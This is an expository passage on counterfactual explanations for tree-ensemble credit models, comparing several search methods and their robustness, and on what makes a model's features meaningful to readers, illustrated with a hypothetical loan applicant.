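The 2017 paper takes the first approach with a method called feature tweaking, which looks at one tree at a time. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) summarises it in three steps:

1. In every tree, list the leaves that give the desired decision.
2. For each of these leaves, find the cheapest change that moves the case into it.
3. Run each changed case through the whole ensemble, discard those that don't get the desired decision and keep the cheapest of the rest.

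In Ana's case, Tree 1 yields one candidate change, lowering r to 0.35. The method discards it because it wins only Tree 1's vote. Tree 2 yields two candidates: raising m to 13, which also wins a single vote, and raising x12 to 0.36, which wins two. Tree 3 yields the same change to x12, as well as lowering r to 0.30, which also wins two votes. The method keeps x12 = 0.36 because it is the smaller change.

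Feature tweaking found the best answer here, but its search did not include lowering r to 0.35 and raising m to 13 together, because no single leaf requires both. If the lender ruled out changes to x12 and Ana couldn't get her debt ratio below 0.33, the combined change would still work, but feature tweaking would find nothing.

This happens often in larger forests. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, tested the method on five datasets with forests of 100 trees. It failed to find a valid counterfactual for 41% of cases on the easiest dataset and 93% on the hardest. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, had earlier found that on six datasets the method's successful answers required changes averaging 1.4 to 31.7 times the smallest possible size. On two more datasets, it found no answers. An applicant who gets such an oversized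 answer may think she has to change far more than she does.

Even so, the 2024 paper on recourse chose feature tweaking for its own experiments, because it is fast and can handle extra constraints.

### Softened splits

Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, make gradients usable by replacing each hard split with a smooth curve. In Tree 1, for example, the approval vote jumps from 0 to 1 when r drops to 0.35. The softened version is

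soft vote = 1/(1 + e^(−σ(0.35 − r)))

where σ sets how steep the curve is. With σ = 20, Ana's soft vote is 0.27 at her current r of 0.40, 0.45 at 0.36 and 0.73 at 0.30. Small improvements now register, so the program can tell which way to go. In a tree with several levels, it multiplies the soft values along each path, so a case belongs partly to every leaf.

The program then minimises the sum of two terms:

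(soft probability of the old decision) + β × d(x, x′)

The number β sets the weight given to distance. The first term applies only while the original ensemble still gives the old decision. The search therefore tends to move away from the starting point until the decision flips, then move back to reduce the distance. It accepts only files that the original ensemble decides differently, so using the softened copy can make the answer farther from the starting point but can't make it invalid.

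Lucic and colleagues compared FOCUS with feature tweaking in 36 settings, combining four datasets, three kinds of tree model and three distances. FOCUS found a counterfactual for every case. The average distance between the original example and its counterfactual was significantly smaller with FOCUS in 20 settings and larger in 8, with no significant difference in the other 8. FOCUS did best with distances that favour many small changes over one large one, because it adjusts many features slightly in each step. Someone like Ana, though, would probably prefer a change to one feature over twenty tiny adjustments. When the distance was a plain sum of differences, which favours fewer changes, neither method was clearly better.

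The steepness also needs tuning. With σ = 200, Ana's soft vote in Tree 1 would be about 0.00005 and the curve would be practically flat again. Blanchart objects to smoothing in general because the gradient vanishes far from a threshold and becomes very large near one, which makes it hard to choose a sensible step size. The method also doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the closest one.

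### Exact search by integer programming

Parmentier and Vidal guarantee the closest answer by turning the whole ensemble into a system of equations and inequalities. Their method, OCEAN, uses mixed-integer programming, a technique for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each level of each tree, a yes-or-no variable records whether the changed case goes left or right. A forest of 100 trees with five levels needs 500 of these.
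2. Other variables record which leaf the case reaches, and constraints allow exactly one leaf per tree.
3. Further constraints keep the trees consistent with each other. If the case satisfies "r at most 0.30" in Tree 3, it must also satisfy "r at most 0.35" in Tree 1.
4. One constraint requires the desired decision to get the most votes.
5. Among all the cases that satisfy these conditions, the solver looks for the one with the lowest cost.

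The solver avoids trying every combination by calculating a lower bound on the size of the change for a whole group of combinations at once. It discards the group if that bound is larger than the smallest change found so far. When nothing is left to explore, the solver has proved that no closer counterfactual exists. Feature tweaking can't give this proof, even when it happens to find the smallest change.

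On eight datasets, OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds per case on average for forests of 100 trees. In the hardest test, with 500 trees, it finished within two minutes, while two older exact methods were still running after five hours. Much of the gain comes from a smaller system of constraints, which had 18,330 non-zero entries for a census dataset, compared with 163,605 for one of the older methods.

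### Searching the boxes directly

OCEAN starts from scratch for every applicant. Blanchart's 2021 method searches boxes, but it builds the ones near each query case when that case arrives. *Counterfactual Maps* works out the approved boxes once, in a preparation stage, and then looks up the nearest one for each applicant.

First, a program converts the ensemble into a list of non-overlapping boxes that give exactly the same decisions, like the short list for Ana's forest. It then arranges the approved boxes in a hierarchy by grouping neighbouring boxes and drawing a larger box around each group. For each applicant, the program first measures the distance to these larger boxes. If the edge of a larger box is further away than the closest approved box found so far, the program can skip everything inside it.

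The table shows the results on a credit-risk dataset, with forests of 100 trees. The time covers preparation and 1,000 cases.

| Method | Total time | Cases without an answer | Distance relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tweaking | 732 s | 63% | 1.0 |
| DiCE | 1,885 s | 17% | 1.3 |
| LIRE | 57 s | 0% | 1.3 |
| EECE | 98 s | 0% | 1.3 |
| OCEAN | 1,279 s | 0% | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual maps | 19 s | 0% | 1.0 |

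DiCE tries random changes without using the structure of the trees. LIRE searches only boxes that contain training cases. EECE, a recent improvement on feature tweaking, also uses LIRE's boxes. The distances cover only cases where a method found an answer, which makes feature tweaking look better than it is.

Preparation can take much longer on other data. On one medical dataset it took nearly eight minutes, but OCEAN took 43 seconds per case, so the lookup saved time overall after about 11 cases. On another, preparation took about nine minutes and OCEAN took only 1.1 seconds per case, so the lookup saved time only after roughly 500 cases.

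For very large forests, Khouna and colleagues also offer a version that stops preparing after a million boxes and leaves the rest of the space unresolved. For each case, it compares the nearest known approved box with the nearest unresolved area. If the approved box is at least as close, nothing in the unresolved area can be closer, so the answer is provably the best. This condition held for every case in their tests. For 1,000 trees on one medical dataset, this version reduced preparation time from 6,633 seconds to 180.

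### Constraint programming and other exact solvers

A lender that has few applicants or changes its model often may still prefer a solver that needs no preparation. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compared several such solvers, including a new one called CPCF, on ten datasets. CPCF uses constraint programming, which gives each variable a list of allowed values and repeatedly removes those that conflict with the constraints.

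The trees treat two values of a feature the same if no threshold lies between them, so CPCF only has to choose between ranges. Ana's debt ratio r has three: at most 0.30, between 0.30 and 0.35, and above 0.35. The program doesn't have to choose between 0.312 and 0.313, because both fall in the middle range. It picks one range for each feature, checks which leaves remain possible and adds up the size of the changes needed to reach the chosen ranges.

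The fastest solver depended on how the ensemble combines its trees' outputs. When each tree casts one full vote, as in Ana's forest, a method called MaxSAT was usually fastest. It translates the problem into true-or-false statements, some of which must hold while others carry a penalty if they fail. Many forests instead average the trees' confidence (a tree might be 70% for approval), and boosted trees add up numerical scores. These numbers make the true-or-false version very large, and CPCF was fastest for these ensembles.

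On the German Credit data, for example, CPCF took a median of 3.4 seconds for a forest of this second kind, and OCEAN took 13.9. In 2021, Parmentier and Vidal reported an average of 1.2 seconds for OCEAN on the same data. The 2026 figure also includes the time to set up the equations, which earlier papers usually left out. Without setup time, CPCF and OCEAN were about equally fast on forests that average confidence.

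These differences affect how long Ana waits but have little effect on what she learns, because all exact solvers minimise the same objective and return x12 = 0.36 for her.

### Counterfactuals without a distance

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) choose which features to change without using a distance measure. They look for a set that is enough to change the decision and contains no unnecessary features. They also identify which other features must stay the same for the new decision to be certain. A complete explanation gives the features to change, their new values and the features to hold fixed.

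For Ana, two such explanations are "x12 = 0.36" and "r = 0.30", neither of which requires holding other features fixed. Trees 2 and 3 approve her at the first value whatever her debt ratio and payment history, and Trees 1 and 3 approve her at the second regardless of m and x12. Lowering r to 0.35 and raising m to 13 doesn't qualify, because lowering r far enough would reverse the decision on its own. The method would therefore miss an option that requires a smaller reduction in Ana's debt.

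To find a set, the algorithm starts with all features free to change and tries to fix them at their current values one at a time. If the decision can still flip, the feature stays fixed; otherwise it becomes free again. The set it finds can depend heavily on the order in which it tries the features. If the algorithm tries r first, it can fix r and m and ends with x12, but if it tries x12 first, it fixes x12 and ends with r. A lender could therefore steer the result towards readable features by testing the unreadable ones first.

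The researchers ran the formal method on boosted trees for 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. The median run took half a second, and the median explanation changed one feature and held seven fixed. On average, the method changed 2.0 features, compared with 2.3 for DiCE. A single changed feature helps Ana only if she can tell what that feature is.

They also tried to list every counterfactual that changes the smallest possible number of features. For 428 predictions, the program hit its five-minute limit. For the rest, the median number of equally small alternatives was 19, and the largest was 17,697. So a lender that shows Ana one example with the fewest changes may be choosing among many, and the choice may depend on a detail of the software.

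### Fixed, linked and few features

The basic problem allows any change at all, including a younger age. Exact solvers let the lender add restrictions:

- A fixed feature keeps its value: x′ᵢ = xᵢ.
- A one-way feature can only rise, x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, or only fall. Age is an obvious example.
- A one-hot group must contain exactly one 1, so nobody becomes both employed and self-employed.
- Linked features must respect a known relation. If the number of overdrafts is zero, the largest overdraft must be zero too.

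In their experiments, Parmentier and Vidal fixed sex and allowed age only to increase. Restrictions on linked features take more work, because someone has to know the relation and write it down. A missed payment might well affect both m and x12, but the solver will treat them as independent unless the lender adds a constraint linking them. Searching over changes to the raw record would avoid this problem.

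If the lender holds x12 constant, Ana's two remaining options are the same size, 1.00. She can lower r to 0.30, or lower it to 0.35 and wait six months without missing a payment. The tie depends on the spreads. If the spread of m were 24 months instead of 12, the second option would have a size of 0.75 and be the smaller change.

There is a case against fixing features, though. Lucic and colleagues argue that people should learn when a decision depended on something they can't change, partly so that they can contest its use. They also doubt that developers should decide in advance which features can be changed, since this differs from person to person. With x12 fixed, Ana would get advice she can follow but might never learn that changing an unlabelled score would have been enough to reverse the decision. If the lender can show two examples, it could compute one with x12 free and one with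 x12 fixed.

Sparsity, meaning that few features change, depends mainly on the choice of distance. The lender can count changed features, add up the differences or use Euclidean distance. Changing x12 alone and changing r alone tie at one each when the lender only counts features. With Euclidean distance and x12 held fixed, the combined change has a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, which is smaller than the 1.00 for changing r alone. A lender that wants short explanations should therefore avoid Euclidean distance, or at least add a penalty for every feature that changes.

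### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

A changed file can satisfy every restriction and still describe an applicant who couldn't exist, or at least one who resembles nobody in the data. Parmentier and Vidal note that random forests tend to choose classes arbitrarily where training cases are scarce. A search for the nearest approved box can easily end up in one of these areas. Laugel and colleagues (2019) call such counterfactuals "unjustified". *Don't Explain Noise* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022) cites their paper among the work on plausibility.

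OCEAN avoids unusual counterfactuals by using an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random until each case is alone in a leaf. Unusual cases end up alone after a few splits, while typical cases take many. OCEAN adds these trees to its equations and requires the counterfactual to go through a minimum number of splits, averaged across the trees. Parmentier and Vidal grew the isolation forest on cases with the desired class and set the minimum to exclude the most unusual 10%.

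| Dataset | Plausible without the requirement | Average cost without it | Average cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Credit-card default | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Census income | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Online news | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the two credit datasets, a plausible counterfactual was more than ten times as far away as the nearest one of any kind. Parmentier and Vidal don't accept that this is a trade-off, because they think a nearby but misleading target doesn't help anyone reach a goal. That seems right for recourse, but a developer looking for odd behaviour in the model may find the implausible counterfactual more useful.

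The share of plausible counterfactuals also depends heavily on the test. In the 2026 solver comparison, about 70% were plausible on both credit datasets even when plausibility wasn't required. That study placed no restrictions on age or sex and sampled more cases, but it's unclear whether these differences explain the gap. Requiring plausibility slowed the search, raising CPCF's median time on German Credit from 3.4 to 12.2 seconds.

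LIRE uses a simpler form of support, accepting only boxes that contain training data. In the tests reported in *Counterfactual Maps*, its average distances were 1.1 to 3.4 times the minimum.

Neither approach would change Ana's result. Cara has an x12 of 0.36 and a file otherwise almost the same as Ana's, so Ana's changed file is plausible. Plausibility requirements rule out hypothetical applicants who resemble no real one, but they don't make a feature meaningful to the reader.

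### What happens when the lender retrains the model

The smallest change always puts the applicant just past a threshold, and retraining the forest can move that threshold. Suppose Ana somehow raises her x12 to 0.36 and reapplies after the lender retrains. If Trees 2 and 3 now split at 0.37, the lender refuses her again. It would refuse Cara too, so using a real applicant as the example wouldn't have protected Ana.

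Forel and colleagues measured how often this happens even when the data stay the same. They trained a random forest of 100 trees, computed the closest counterfactuals exactly, and then trained a second forest on the same data with new random draws. They counted a counterfactual as valid if the second forest also gave it the desired decision.

| Dataset | Still valid |
|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 92% |
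| Phishing websites | 80% |
| Census income | 62% |
| Student performance | 39% |
| German Credit | 35% |
| Online news | 32% |
| Credit-card default | 27% |
| Spam | 17% |

Fewer than half remained valid on five of the eight datasets, including both credit datasets. Results were worst on data with many important continuous features and best on data with a few important features, especially if these were categories or whole numbers. This is a concern for computed scores like x12, which are usually continuous.

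Adding more trees doesn't help. Each tree in a random forest is an independent draw that approves a given file x′ with some probability p(x′), so the number of approvals among N trees follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Where p is exactly 0.5, a new forest is about as likely to refuse as to approve, whether it has 101 trees or 10,001. The closest counterfactual tends to be near such a point because it has only just enough votes. Many results are below 50%, probably because the search picks the nearest box that had a majority in one particular forest, and some of those majorities were due to luck.

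Forel and colleagues conclude that such counterfactuals mostly explain noise in the training procedure. This criticism is fair if the lender wants to explain what its data imply about applicants like Ana. But one particular forest refused her, and it is still true that this forest would have approved her at 0.36, although that isn't reliable advice for her next application.

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with boosted trees. After they removed a single training case from German Credit and retrained the model, about 73% of the counterfactuals from feature tweaking and from FOCUS remained valid, compared with 92.5% of nearest unlike neighbours, which are real cases. They also tested a bigger change by training separate models on the two halves of a home-credit dataset, and only 35% of the nearest unlike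 neighbours remained valid.

### Making a counterfactual last

For random forests, Forel and colleagues propose requiring more than a bare majority of votes. If each tree approves x′ with probability p, the lender can calculate how high p must be for a new forest to approve x′ with, say, 95% probability. The required p is about 0.59 for 100 trees and about 0.54 for 400. The lender uses the share of approving trees in its current forest as an estimate of p. With 100 trees, it therefore searches for the closest file with at least 59 votes instead of 51, which is no harder than the original search.

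This worked on seven of the eight datasets. The spam data needed an extra margin, because the share of votes in one forest is only an estimate of p. Forel and colleagues report that a small increase in distance usually produced a large increase in validity. Using isolation forests to require plausibility pushed the counterfactuals much further away without making them robust, so a lender that wants plausible and robust counterfactuals has to require each property separately.

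The calculation assumes independent trees, which rules out boosting, where each tree corrects the earlier ones. Dutta and colleagues therefore take another approach with their method, RobX. They draw 1,000 random points around a counterfactual, run them through the model and compute

stability = (average output) − (standard deviation of the outputs)

A counterfactual scores higher in a large, uniformly approved area than next to a threshold. If x12 runs from 0 to 1 and the random points have a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the RobX experiments, about 46% of the points around Ana's 0.36 would fall at or below 0.35. When a counterfactual scores too low, RobX finds nearby real cases that pass the test and moves the counterfactual towards them in small steps until it passes too.

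The next table gives the results for models trained on different halves of the home-credit data. The FACE method looks for counterfactuals it can reach through a chain of similar real cases.

| Starting method | Valid before | Cost before | Valid after RobX | Cost after RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tweaking | 19% | 0.19 | 100% | 1.55 |
| FOCUS | 30% | 0.21 | 100% | 1.52 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 35% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.61 |
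| FACE | 89% | 2.86 | 100% | 2.30 |

In Dutta and colleagues' results, the cost rises about eightfold for feature tweaking and sevenfold for FOCUS, although they write that it rises "only slightly" for the first three methods. A simpler fix, running FOCUS with an approval cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.5, had a lower cost (0.59) and kept 92% of the counterfactuals valid. But these counterfactuals looked less like real applicants, whereas RobX made counterfactuals more typical.

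No method can protect against every change to the model. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble, there is another that invalidates all of its counterfactuals from a given dataset. We also wouldn't always want protection, since a lender may have good reason to change its standards after an economic shock. Dutta and colleagues also consider letting the lender keep a record of past counterfactuals and honour them even if the new model would still reject the applicant. They object that this would take storage and be unfair to a nearly identical applicant who never received such a promise. The unfairness is a real problem, but storage seems a minor one for a lender that keeps application files anyway.

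Later work has made exact search much faster, but the 2026 solver comparison still lists robustness among the goals for future versions of CPCF.

Ana's forest is too small for the binomial calculation, but the lender could require all three trees to vote for approval instead of two. The smallest change would then be to lower r to 0.35 and raise x12 to 0.36, a change of size 0.60. Ana would keep her approval even if any one tree changed its vote after retraining. She would also have a debt target she can understand, but she would still need to raise x12.

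## What makes a feature meaningful to a reader

The search methods treat x12 no differently from a debt ratio unless the lender adds restrictions. They rely on the assumption that "examining an instance's features will make sense to the user", where an instance is a single case. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han state this assumption in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) for explanations of single decisions, whether these change a case or rank its features by importance. They write that it fails if the features are too low-level or if someone has disguised them, for example to protect privacy.

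Their own examples show a milder form of the problem. They simulated a lender's decisions on real loans from Lending Club, and one explanation reads "Credit denied because {'fico_range_high', 'fico_range_low'} are below average." Many American borrowers would recognise FICO as a credit score, but they would have to guess that the two names are the top and bottom of the range their score falls in, and so amount to a single reason.

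### The properties in the taxonomy

Zytek and colleagues argue that "interpretable" is too vague to describe what a feature needs. Papers often use it for any feature that a person chose or that has a plain-language name, but such features still confused people in the team's own projects. The team therefore split interpretability into separate properties. Many of their examples come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

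| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the reader knows | Age | M_miss_DOB |
| Human-worded | The phrasing most natural to the reader | Gender: male | Gender is male: true |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe that the feature is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Car colour |
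| Abstract concept | Several entries combined into an idea that readers already use | Participation in an online course | Horsepower |
| Trackable | A clear link back to the raw record | Test grade over time | An unexplained "quality" score |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the value | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |
| Predictive | A correlation with the outcome in the data | x12 | Car colour |
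| Model-compatible | A format that the model accepts without an error | Horsepower | Car colour as a word |
| Model-ready | The exact form that the developers intended for the model | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower |

Only three of these properties imply another. A human-worded feature is always readable, a simulatable one is always trackable, and a model-ready one is always model-compatible. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, "yearly miles travelled" is trackable because it clearly comes from the mileage record, but it isn't simulatable because the reader can't recompute it without knowing whether it is a total, an average or a trend.

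A feature can have any of the remaining properties without the others. Readers can understand and picture a car's colour, for example, even though it has no obvious bearing on speed. Horsepower is relevant to speed, but once it is normalised, few people could say whether 0.8 is a lot.

Zytek and colleagues credit the numerical version of the "quality" score with every property in their main comparison, from readable to model-ready, but in a separate comparison they mark a quality score as neither trackable nor simulatable. A feature can therefore be easy to read but impossible to check. If the lender renamed x12 "account health", Ana would find her refusal letter easier to read but would be no better able to spot a mistake in the score.

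Zytek and colleagues leave causality and actionability out of their taxonomy. They consider both essential but think they need a separate discussion. The omission matters for Ana because a feature such as age can be readable, understandable and meaningful even though she can't act on it.

### Three ways a feature can fail

In this taxonomy, "meaningful" means only that the reader has reason to think the feature is relevant to the outcome. In the wider sense, a feature is non-meaningful if the reader can't read it, can't reason about it, or can't connect it with the outcome.

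These failures need different remedies, and fixing one often exposes another. For example, a model that scores reports of possible child abuse has a feature coded M_miss_DOB. Anyone can understand the name when it is written out as "mother is missing date of birth", but the reader will then wonder why a missing date should affect a child's risk.

The same could happen with x12. Suppose the lender first labels it "account activity score". Ana can read that, but she can't tell whether a gap of 0.05 is large. If the lender then explains that the score mostly reflects how often she moves money between her own accounts, she can reason about it, and she may well ask what it has to do with repaying a loan.

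It is debatable whether a lender should always avoid features that readers can't connect with the outcome. Zytek and colleagues point out that a model limited to features people already find meaningful can't discover unexpected patterns, some of which may be real and valuable. But a reader's confusion can be a useful warning. A missing date of birth, for example, may reflect how someone filled in a form rather than anything about the family, and a model that relies on it could go wrong when the form changes. Unreadable feature names don't help a model discover patterns, so they are justified only where privacy requires them.

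### Experience from five fields

The taxonomy grew out of projects in five fields, and the child-welfare project gives the clearest evidence that features can be the main obstacle. Social workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score comes from a lasso regression, a very simple model that adds up weighted features. People had built its 400 or more features by hand and described them in ordinary language. Even so, in user studies of an explanation tool called Sibyl, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation.

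Some features were confusingly worded. The social workers stumbled over "role of child is sibling is FALSE" and preferred "the child has no siblings." Other features, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed irrelevant to them. One expert saw that two missing parental dates of birth had lowered a child's risk score and said, "I can't imagine [that] is protective."

In the cybersecurity project, the model looked for infected computers that contact their attackers through long lists of generated internet addresses. Its features, such as the number of failed address lookups and the randomness of the names, made sense. But the security analysts got more use out of the DNS logs, the original records of those lookups, because they had to investigate the specific addresses.

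Six clinicians from heart surgery teams, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, worked with a model that predicted complications after surgery. They found some features that summarised a signal harder to interpret than the signal itself. For instance, a patient's mean heart rate was less useful to them without the heart-rate curve.

Satellite engineers had trouble with imputed values, which software fills in where a measurement is missing, because the charts did not distinguish them from real readings. The engineers asked for a marker. In online education, broad concepts such as participation were the most useful to instructors, provided they could see which data went into them.

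All this evidence comes from field experience. Zytek and colleagues report no controlled comparison between a group that saw the original features and one that saw improved features. They also drew their lessons from tools they had built or helped to build. Still, similar complaints came up in very different jobs, so the problems are probably common. But we can't tell from these projects how often unclear features lead to worse decisions, or which property a lender should fix first.

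### Steps that remove meaning

Many of these problems start when a developer prepares the data. The table lists common steps and what each one takes away from the reader.

| Step | What the reader loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising | The unit, and a sense of what counts as large | Normalised horsepower |
| Taking a logarithm or a root | The familiar quantity | log(humidity) |
| One-hot coding | Natural wording | "Gender is male: true" |
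| Equal-width bins | Boundaries that match something real | Equal age bands instead of infant, toddler and teenager |
| Averaging | The events behind the number | Mean heart rate |
| Unmarked imputation | Knowing which values are real | A filled-in satellite reading |
| Component scores and embeddings | Any named quantity | Dimension 417 of a diagnosis |

Some of these steps can be reversed before anyone sees the explanation. Averaging features or adding them up can also help. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the child-welfare model's separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals would be easier to understand as one total. No single level of detail suits every reader, since the surgeons wanted more and the social workers had too much.

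Embeddings are the most extreme case in the table. An embedding replaces an item with a long list of numbers, chosen so that related items get similar lists. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) describes one for medical diagnosis codes, of which the American system has about 70,000. The embedding turns each code into 1,024 numbers and averages the lists for all of a patient's diagnoses. The averaged list predicts well, but no single number in it stands for anything a doctor would recognise.

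Their alternative scores each patient on a few hundred named disease groups, based on how closely the patient's diagnoses resemble each group. Boosted trees predicted about as well from these scores as from the embedding. Doctors know the names, which is a big improvement, but there is a new risk of misreading the scores, because a patient can score above zero for a disease group without having any disease in it. One version of the method has a feature named after the code for a "do not resuscitate" order, and a high value means only that the patient's diagnoses resemble that code. A doctor in a hurry could easily think the patient has such an order. Vatiwutipong and colleagues themselves warn against reading the values too literally.

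### The same feature for different readers

A feature is meaningful only to a reader who knows what it refers to. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example from advertising, where a model predicts which Facebook users are over 50 from the pages they have Liked. A typical explanation is that a user would not have seen the advertisement if they had not Liked certain pages. The user presumably knows those pages, but an analyst at the advertising firm may never have heard of them.

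The researchers therefore adjusted the search to prefer popular pages. For one user, the explanation changed from two pages with 1,353 and 2,248 Likes to four better-known ones, including Pink Floyd with 43,045. The analyst gets familiar names but has to read a longer explanation.

The three features in Ana's file also look different to different readers. The table assumes that the lender has written out r and m in words but left x12 as it is.

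| Feature | Ana | Loan officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, debt payments divided by income | Readable, understandable and meaningful; she can recompute it roughly | The same, and a standard term in the job | Simulatable exactly |
| m, months since the last missed payment | Readable, understandable and meaningful; she can check it against her bank statements | The same, and trackable in the payment history | Simulatable, including any filled-in values |
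| x12 | Fails in all three ways | Perhaps a familiar code, but not a quantity to reason about | Simulatable and known to be predictive |

Even r is not fully transparent. Ana can divide her debt payments by her income, but she may not know whether the lender counts rent as a debt payment or uses income before tax. r is trackable for her, but it becomes simulatable only when the lender gives its exact definition.

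The feature m is a problem for people who have never missed a payment. They have no missed payment to count from, so the lender has to fill in something, perhaps 999. If Ana saw an approved applicant with an m of 999, she might conclude that the lender expects 83 years of punctual payments, whereas the developer would know at once that the number is a placeholder.

How meaningful x12 is to a reader depends a lot on their access to data. A developer who can test the score on thousands of past loans has reason to believe it is related to repayment, even if they can't explain why. The loan officer can't run that test and has to judge the score by whether it makes sense.

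Readers also want different things. Zytek and colleagues found that the child-welfare workers needed meaningful features because they trusted their own way of deciding and didn't plan to change it much. People who hope to learn something new from a model might be content with features they merely understand. A loan officer checking Ana's refusal is more like the child-welfare workers, but an analyst looking for new signs of default could be quite interested in a feature whose relevance nobody can yet explain.

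### Attempts to measure it

Before 2022, researchers wrote a lot about interpretable features but rarely measured them. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine-learning papers published since 2015 that used the phrase "interpretable features" or a close equivalent. They found 106, against 13,104 that mentioned features at all. Of these 106, 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of those 49 offered a concrete definition. Across all 106, 30 gave at least a brief definition or a way to quantify the idea. Seven of those 30 defined interpretable features as ones that people had chosen or engineered, or ones similar to those. The search will have missed papers that used other words, so researchers may have defined or measured interpretable features somewhat more often than these counts show.

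Only one of the 106 papers measured interpretability directly with users. Its researchers gave 35 online workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate the feature's value for new data, which tests whether the feature is simulatable.

The most careful attempt since then is a questionnaire that measures how well people understand a feature, introduced in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,440 people rated features from medicine, hiring and lending, including credit score and debt, by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I know what this feature measures." The questionnaire has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones.

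The answers fell into two groups, one about what the feature is and how its values work, and one about whether it is a sensible input for the prediction. In the half of the sample held out for confirmation, the two groups correlated at 0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categorical ones. A model that treated all the statements as measuring one thing fitted the data much worse. This supports the taxonomy's distinction between understandable and meaningful features, although people seem to separate the two less sharply when features are categorical.

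The questionnaire has some weaknesses for judging examples like Ana's. One of the relevance statements is about whether it is fair that the feature influences the outcome, so an applicant who fully understood a feature but objected to its use would lower its "understandability" score. A focus group suggested adding a statement about whether people know how a change in the feature would change the outcome. Readers of a counterfactual example need to know this, but the final version has no such statement.

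Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) say that ratings should come from the people who will read the explanations, since patients and doctors need different explanations. A lender that asked its own analysts to rate x12 would learn little about what x12 means to Ana.

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), the same team tested whether the ratings lead to better explanations. They collected about 30 ratings per feature for two datasets, one on phone customers who switch provider and one on signs of smoking. The average ratings fell within narrow ranges, from 3.52 to 4.52 out of 5 for the phone data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the smoking data. Raters may have overstated how much they understood.

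The team then trained two random forests on each dataset. The first used the five most important features, and the second used the five most understandable of the eight or nine most important. On the smoking data, the second forest used age and weight in place of two blood measurements, gtp and serum creatinine. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, was 75.4% for the first forest and 75.5% for the second.

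Participants then read short texts that explained predictions by naming the influential features. When asked which of two explanations they understood better, they chose the one with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the phone data and about 71.5% for the smoking data. But when other participants rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the ratings of the two versions differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. So people noticed the difference mainly when they saw both versions side by side, whereas an applicant normally sees only one.

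Preferring understandable features reduced accuracy only slightly, but both forests in the comparison had only five features. On the smoking data, forests with all 24 features averaged 83.1% accuracy, so cutting the number to five probably reduced accuracy far more than preferring understandable features did.

Other attempts are smaller. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024), 41 people rated the relevance of 100 features that a language model had proposed. They judged 27 clearly relevant and four clearly irrelevant, but irrelevance is only one of the three things that can go wrong with a feature. Vatiwutipong and colleagues graded five of the taxonomy's properties as present, partly present or absent in their medical features. They relied on their own judgement because, they write, no quantitative measure is widely accepted.

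These newer studies all record opinions about features, and none repeated the stricter test of giving people a formula and checking whether they could work out the value.

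## How unclear features turn examples into misleading explanations

Even if the lender chooses Cara with a sensible distance, finds the smallest change by exact search and reports both correctly, Ana can misunderstand why it refused her and what she could do about it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation misleading if it is faithful to the model but leaves gaps that readers easily fill with wrong guesses. Unclear features create such gaps in at least five ways.

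### A neighbour whose similarity the reader cannot judge

The lender sends Ana her own file next to Cara's. Ana can see that their debt ratios and payment histories are almost the same, but she can't judge the gap of 0.05 in x12. It would be negligible on a score that runs from 0 to 100, but if most applicants scored between 0.30 and 0.36, it would cover nearly that whole range.

The forest applied the same rules to Ana and Cara, but because Cara looks almost identical to her, Ana may well conclude that the lender decides at random or has something against her. To see that the rules were the same, Ana would need to know the usual range of x12 and that two of the three trees have a threshold at 0.35, between her score and Cara's. She might still object that such a small gap shouldn't decide a loan, but her objection would then be to the actual rule.

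If the lender shows her Ben instead, she can see that his debt ratio is much worse than hers. But she doesn't know whether a high x12 is good or bad, so she can't tell whether his x12 of 0.10 makes him an even weaker applicant or makes up for his debts.

Close examples can confuse people even when the features are easy to understand. In interviews, Jin and colleagues showed people mock-ups of explanations, including some for recognising birds. One counterfactual example showed two similar birds side by side and highlighted their differences. One participant liked the contrast but worried that it would make them remember the wrong thing. Others were confused when a set of similar examples had different predictions. Highlighting can help with birds because people can see how the beaks differ. In Ana's case, it would draw her attention to x12, a feature whose name doesn't tell her what it means.

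### One changed score, many changes in the world

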